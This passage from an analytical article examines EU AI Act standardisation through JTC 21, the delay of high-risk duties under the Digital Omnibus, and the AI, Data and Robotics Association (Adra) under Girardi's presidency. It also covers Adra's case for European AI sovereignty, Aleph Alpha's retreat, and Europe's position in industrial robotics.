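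Once the Commission has published the reference to the European standard, authorities will presume that the firm complies with Article 9 if it follows the standard. But the Act does not set the largest acceptable gap between men and women. A standard could set a number or require the firm to choose its own and write down the reasons.

### Who decides which risks are acceptable?

That choice led to the main criticism. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, points out that the EU's system is meant to leave political decisions to the EU's institutions and only technical ones to standards bodies. It describes JTC 21's standards as mostly about procedure and documentation, and proposes a benchmarking institute to address questions that the committee avoids or answers badly. Under a purely procedural standard, the firm in the example would set its own limit on discrimination.

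A standard that set a numerical limit would raise the opposite problem, because a private committee would then decide how much discrimination the law tolerates. Volpato argues that the Commission gave the committee almost no guidance on such questions. Its request refers in general terms to the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights but does not specify which rights matter or how to weigh them against each other. The Commission also told CEN and CENELEC to "gather relevant expertise", thereby admitting that they lacked it. Volpato doubts that this arrangement is fully compatible with *Meroni*, a 1958 judgment that stops public authorities from delegating wide discretion to private bodies.

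Another concern is who writes the standards. Large companies can afford to send staff to years of meetings, while groups that represent consumers, workers and the environment have fewer resources and no vote on harmonised standards in CEN and CENELEC. An organisation that had already questioned the Commission about JTC 21's transparency and range of experts complained to the European Ombudsman.

Defenders of the process reply that it has become more open and that the Commission keeps control. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 3* (2024) says the aim is to "help develop standards for fundamental rights" without standardising the rights themselves. The confederation has worked on the standards for risk management and quality management, according to CEN and CENELEC's *Shaping European Standards Supporting the AI Act*. The Act also requires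 those involved to seek a balanced representation of interests. If a standard is late or neglects fundamental rights, the Commission can write its own "common specifications" instead.

This defence is reasonable for standards that tell a company how to test and what to record, but much less convincing for decisions about how much harm is acceptable. The Commission's power to step in is the best safeguard in principle, but Volpato doubts that the Commission has the technical staff to use it, and it already relies on private consultants to check the standards it receives. Elected legislators, or at least the Commission, should set the few thresholds that express a political choice, and engineers should decide the rest.

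### Adra's part in the standards

No source shows that Girardi held a role in UNI, UNI/CT 533 or JTC 21. Adra's unsigned slides for a June 2025 networking event, *AI-Data-Robotics Brokerage* (2025), describe the association's work under her presidency. They list four tasks: making companies aware that standards matter, connecting industry's expertise with the law's requirements, supporting sector-specific standards, and helping the parties agree. Standardisation is also one of Adra's 15 topic groups.

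Adra also had a commercial reason for wanting Europe to lead on standards for generative AI in robots. It valued the market at tens of billions of euros and said no international standards existed for it. Early standards would let European manufacturers certify their products and organise their supply chains around them. Adra also asked for the AI Act's standards to be consistent with each sector's existing rules, much as DIGITALEUROPE had in 2023.

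The slides describe what Adra intended to do but give no example of a standard that it changed. ETUC's 2024 newsletter lists a similarly named body, Adra-E, among JTC 21's partner or liaison organisations, but this does not show that Adra itself had a seat.

Technical committees need people who build robots, and an association that explains JTC 21 would help a small manufacturer that has never heard of it. But the same slides invite members to "Influence EU Policy & Standards" and to strengthen industry's collective influence, and industry is already the best-represented group in the process. The public that Pop AI tries to reach needs representation there much more.

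### The standards are late

The Act came into force in August 2024 and gave makers of high-risk systems two or three years to prepare, depending on the type. JTC 21 could not keep to that timetable. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC (2025) announced an "exceptional package of measures" to speed up the most important standards.

On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments to the EU's digital laws. According to ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 12* (2025), the proposal tied the start of the high-risk duties to the availability of harmonised standards and other support. In February, DIGITALEUROPE (2026) called the delay urgent because the standards would not be ready, but asked legislators to deal with it separately from deeper reform. It said makers of machinery, medical technology and industrial software were already struggling with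 overlapping rules.

The amendment took effect in July 2026. According to BitMAT's *AI Act*, the duties now start in December 2027 for systems on the list of sensitive uses and in August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. These are delays of 16 months and one year, respectively. The separate duties for general-purpose models were already in force.

The standards were still under development in the spring of 2026, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. It is unclear whether the Commission had published a reference to any of them by December.

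Some delay was justified because, without standards, each company would have had to work out for itself what Article 9 requires. That is easier for a multinational with a legal department than for the start-ups in Girardi's survey. But the Act allowed the Commission to write common specifications if standards were late. Postponing the duties was simpler, but the people the law was supposed to protect bear the consequences. For most of 2027, applicants whom biased software ranks too low will not have the protection of Article 9.

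Neither Girardi nor Adra appears to have commented publicly on the Omnibus, so it is not known whether Girardi thinks it strikes the balance she called for in Madrid.

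## Adra and the case for European AI independence

Girardi has argued for European AI mostly as a representative of Adra. BDVA, CAIRNE, ELLIS, EurAI and euRobotics founded the association on 21 May 2021, according to Adra. BDVA works on industrial data and euRobotics on robots, while the other three are networks of AI researchers. Adra has more than 180 member organisations, including manufacturers, start-ups, universities and public bodies.

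### How Adra works

Adra signed its agreement with the European Commission on 23 June 2021, according to INESC-ID, a Portuguese research institute that later joined. The partnership runs until 2030. Girardi told Italian deputies in 2023 that the Commission would invest up to €1.3 billion through Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme, and that Adra would bring in up to €1.3 billion in private money. The two sums together come to at most about €260 million a year for AI, data and robotics combined.

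Adra influences public research funding by gathering its members' views into a research agenda and recommending topics to the Commission. The Commission then publishes work programmes that list the research it will pay for, and organisations compete for the grants, which Adra does not award. The current agenda is Heintz, Belbachir and Curry (2026), *Strategic Research, Innovation, and Deployment Agenda 2025-2027*. Its six priorities are new technical foundations, trustworthy general-purpose systems, shared data and models, robots, AI for science, and tools for complying with the law. Girardi is not among its editors or listed contributors, so the agenda is weak evidence of her own views.

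After the Commission publishes its calls, Adra helps find experts and applicants. In slides for a Canadian audience in May 2025, Adra (2025) promoted a call for trustworthy generative AI in robotics and industrial automation, very close to what it had been asking for. This suggests that the Commission listens to Adra, though the Commission may have reached the same view by itself.

Adra's members stand to gain from the funding it calls for. In its slides, Adra tells prospective members that they can "secure funding" for new technology. In *Martel joins Adra enhancing its presence*, Martel Innovate, a member, described working with partners and clients on the partnership's upcoming calls. Its chief executive, Monique Calisti, later won a seat on Adra's board. None of this is improper, and the Commission needs advice from people who know the field. But organisations that recommend research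 topics and then apply for the grants are unlikely to conclude that Europe should spend less on research. The Commission also pays for some of the advice by funding DFKI's *Adra-e*, a project of 15 organisations that supports the partnership and helped with the research agenda.

### Her rise to president

Girardi was first an ordinary member of Adra's board, according to her undated AIxIA biography. PAL Robotics' *The AI, Data and Robotics Association*, also undated, names Marina Bill of the engineering company ABB as president. Girardi probably succeeded Bill, and she was president by the Madrid symposium in September 2023.

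Adra opened nominations for a board election in June 2025, and Martel Innovate's *Dr Monique Calisti elected to ADRA Board of Directors* confirms that members chose a new board. Girardi apparently remained president. SPRINT Robotics (2025), a group that promotes robots for inspection and maintenance, still described her as president on 21 December, when it reported a cooperation agreement she had signed in Amsterdam. Adra planned another election for 20 May 2026, according to its *Board of Directors Nomination*. No source gives the result, so it is unclear whether she is still president.

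### Her argument for European models

On a slide she showed the deputies in November 2023, Girardi argued that Italian and European companies mostly used American generative models and that there was no good European alternative. She said the American models had limits and risks, including bias and hallucinations (false statements that a model presents as fact). She therefore considered it important to develop models in Europe and train them "sui valori europei" (on European values). This would take money, data, computing power, skilled people and large public-private partnerships.

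Hallucinations are a poor reason to build a European model, because they come from how language models work and a model trained in Turin would invent facts too. Bias is a better reason, because developers choose the text a model learns from and reward the kinds of answer they prefer. An American model therefore reflects choices that Europeans had little say in. Girardi does not make this point on her slide, but her argument depends on it. She also does not specify there which values she means or how a developer would train a model on them. Some of those values are already in the AI Act, which also applies to American models on the European market.

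Adra later offered a stronger argument, that Europe should not depend on others for something as important as AI. In its June 2025 slides, Adra (2025) called foundation models "critical infrastructure" and warned of the risks of relying on technology from outside the EU. A foreign supplier, or its government, could raise prices, change the terms or cut off access. European companies can reduce this risk by running open-weight models, which anyone can download, on their own computers. Nobody can take such a model away, but companies still depend on its developer for the next one. The best open-weight models are now Chinese, so using them does little for European values.

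### What became of Aleph Alpha

Girardi gave Aleph Alpha, a German developer of language models, as her example of the partnerships Europe needed. The company had announced a funding round of more than $500 million that same month, with German industrial groups among the backers.

Aleph Alpha did not become the European alternative she hoped for. In 2024 it stopped trying to compete with the largest general-purpose models and turned to software that helps companies and public bodies use AI, including models from other developers. In *The EU's AI Power Play*, a paper for the think tank Carnegie Europe, Csernatoni (2025) blames a lack of capital for the difficulties of Aleph Alpha and its French rival Mistral. American firms received 61% of the world's AI funding and European firms 6%.

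This weakens Girardi's example more than her diagnosis, since money was first on her list of what Europe lacked. But it also points to a problem missing from her slide. A leading model falls behind within months, and its developer then has to pay for the next one, which usually costs more. A partnership that can afford one good model therefore gives Europe only a short period of independence. To keep up, somebody has to fund new models for years, perhaps without a profit, and Girardi did not suggest who should do so.

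### What Adra did

Adra set up a taskforce on generative AI in 2023. Adra says the taskforce supported the Commission's AI innovation package of January 2024 and AI-BOOST, an EU scheme that runs competitions for AI developers. It also lists "alignment" with Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness as a result. All of these initiatives came from outside the taskforce, whose own idea was a generative AI incubator within a consortium of European countries that works on language technology. Adra lists the incubator only as a proposal.

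The incubator would have used what Adra calls a challenge-based approach, in which a funder sets a problem, pays several teams to work on it, and keeps paying only those that reach each milestone. Heintz and colleagues want something similar for robots, a "European Robotics Catalyst". Industry would choose the problems, public bodies would act as early customers, and independent managers could end failing projects. This is the best idea in Adra's programme because it would show early whether a company like Aleph Alpha could compete, and would give it customers if it could.

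On 29 January 2025, Adra issued a joint statement with the European AI Forum and EIT Digital. President Trump had just announced Stargate, a plan to invest up to $500 billion in American AI infrastructure. *European AI Associations Call for European AI Sovereignty* (Pingen, 2025) reports that the groups urged the EU to build an "EU AI Stack", an open and energy-efficient AI infrastructure under European control. They also wanted less bureaucracy, more private investment, encouragement for entrepreneurs and wider use of European AI. They warned that Europe would otherwise fall behind and depend even more on foreign suppliers.

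A stack is a set of technologies arranged in layers, each relying on those below it. Pingen does not list the layers of the EU AI Stack. EuroStack, a separate proposal with a similar aim, has chips, computing, storage and connectivity at the bottom, and models, platforms and applications on top. Adra probably had something equally broad in mind, since its June 2025 slides call for European control over the "full technology stack". Adra's partnership with the Commission could not pay for that. Even if both sides invest the full €1.3 billion, the total will be less than 1% of the sum announced for Stargate.

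### Physical AI

Adra thinks Europe has its best chance in robotics. It published a policy paper on generative AI and robotics on 11 December 2024. According to Adra's summary, generative AI helps robots understand their surroundings, respond to people naturally and adapt to new tasks, while robots give the AI a physical presence, which provides real-world data and a place to test what it has learned. Adra recommended European foundation models for robots, more investment in physics and mechatronics, joint development of hardware and software, and standards for safe use.

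Girardi took up the theme in a keynote in Barcelona on 13 May 2025. The only record of it is the abstract in the programme of IOT Solutions World Congress, which may differ from what she said. The abstract defines physical AI as the convergence of advanced AI, robotics and connected devices. According to the abstract, AI is moving out of the cloud and into machines that respond in real time, so Europe's strength in robotics, automation and industrial AI could become a major advantage. The Commission's plan to mobilise €200 billion for AI gives Europe the opportunity to use it. The abstract also lists three obstacles: gaps in standards, security risks and the energy that AI consumes.

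The ministry expert group had recommended much the same focus for Italy in 2019, so this is one of the most consistent themes in the work she has been part of. It is more convincing than her argument for European chatbots. American developers could train language models on internet text, which was as available to them as to anyone in Europe. There is no comparable public data on how a gripper should hold a slippery part or what a worn bearing sounds like. Much of that knowledge is in factories, and Europe has many of them.

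The figures on robots partly support her. European companies installed about 85,000 industrial robots in 2024. American companies installed 38,000 in 2025, up 11% from the year before, according to preliminary figures from the International Federation of Robotics. China installed about 295,000 in 2024, more than the rest of the world combined. So Europe is well ahead of the United States in the use of industrial robots, but its main rival is China, which also has the factories to collect the data.

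Europeans own less of the robotics industry than the number of robots suggests. The Chinese company Midea has owned the German robot maker KUKA for years. In October 2025 ABB, Marina Bill's company, agreed to sell its robotics business to SoftBank of Japan, one of the companies behind Stargate. Heintz and colleagues still call Europe a world leader in robotics, but warn that rapid progress in Asia and North America threatens its position.

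The case also depends on whether robots will need software built for each machine and task. If they do, European manufacturers have a real advantage. But if one general model can learn to control almost any robot, its developer may earn most of the profit, and that developer is more likely to be American or Chinese. Adra seems aware of this, since it also wants European foundation models for robots. Europe would then still have to pay to build large models, even if it focused on physical AI, and that cost was the problem with Girardi's 2023 proposal.

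### Can Europe afford independence?

Europe starts far behind in AI. According to figures Csernatoni cites from Draghi's report, 73% of the world's foundation models since 2017 came from the United States and 15% from China. In 2023 EU companies attracted $8 billion of venture capital for AI, against $68 billion in the United States. These figures are a few years old, but the order has not changed, and in December 2026 the strongest public models are all American.

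Europe's position in computing is no better. Amazon, Google and Microsoft have nearly 70% of the European cloud market, while the largest European provider has 2%. The Commission plans very large AI data centres called gigafactories, but in January 2026 Heintz and colleagues still described them as something for the future.

The German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung estimated in February 2025 that complete digital independence would cost €300 billion over ten years, and suggested starting with a €10 billion fund. The Commission's €200 billion is not directly comparable, because it is a target for public and private money together and is for AI alone, while the estimate covers everything from raw materials to office software. Europe is unlikely to achieve independence at every layer. It would do better to choose a few where losing access would hurt most or where it already has an advantage,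 such as industrial robots. The programme Adra presented in 2025 instead calls for a complete European AI value chain.

### Adoption and protections

Another objection is that Europe would gain more from using AI than from building it, just as countries grew richer from electricity without having invented the generator. Only 11% of EU companies used AI when Draghi wrote his report, against a target of 75% by 2030. A small manufacturer that starts using an American model today will probably gain more than one that waits years for a European model of the same quality.

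Girardi would agree with part of this, since her 2023 plan put bringing AI into companies first, before the question of which AI to use. Adra has also moved in this direction. Its agreement with SPRINT Robotics is meant to identify what companies that use robots need, and the theme of its October 2026 forum was "Apply AI where it matters", according to INESC TEC's *Porto will welcome more than 500 AI, data and robotics experts* (2026).

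Adra responds to the objection by proposing that governments buy European AI, which would both speed up adoption and support European developers. This works if the European product is about as good as the foreign one. If it is much worse, hospitals and tax offices will provide poorer service for the sake of Europe's independence. The policy makes most sense for defence, power grids and other uses where a sudden loss of access would be dangerous.

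Csernatoni raises a different worry, that the EU will weaken its protections to compete. The Commission had already shelved a planned law on liability for harm caused by AI. Like Adra, she wants more investment and European infrastructure, but she denies that regulation is the main reason Europe is behind. She blames a fragmented market, too little venture capital for risky projects, and dependence on foreign cloud companies. On this view, looser rules would remove safeguards without producing a European rival to OpenAI.

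The evidence supports most of this. Aleph Alpha ran short of money before most of the AI Act's obligations applied, so the Act is unlikely to have caused its retreat. The prospect of strict rules may still have deterred some investors.

Girardi does not appear to have replied to this worry. Adra's research agenda calls for both regulation and innovation to reduce the risks of AI, and it makes compliance tools a research priority, so Adra does not seem hostile to the rules. But the January 2025 statement asked the EU to cut bureaucracy, and Pingen's summary does not specify which rules the groups had in mind. Cutting bureaucracy could mean shortening grant applications, which would harm nobody, or reducing the duties of companies that sell high-risk systems, which is what Csernatoni fears.
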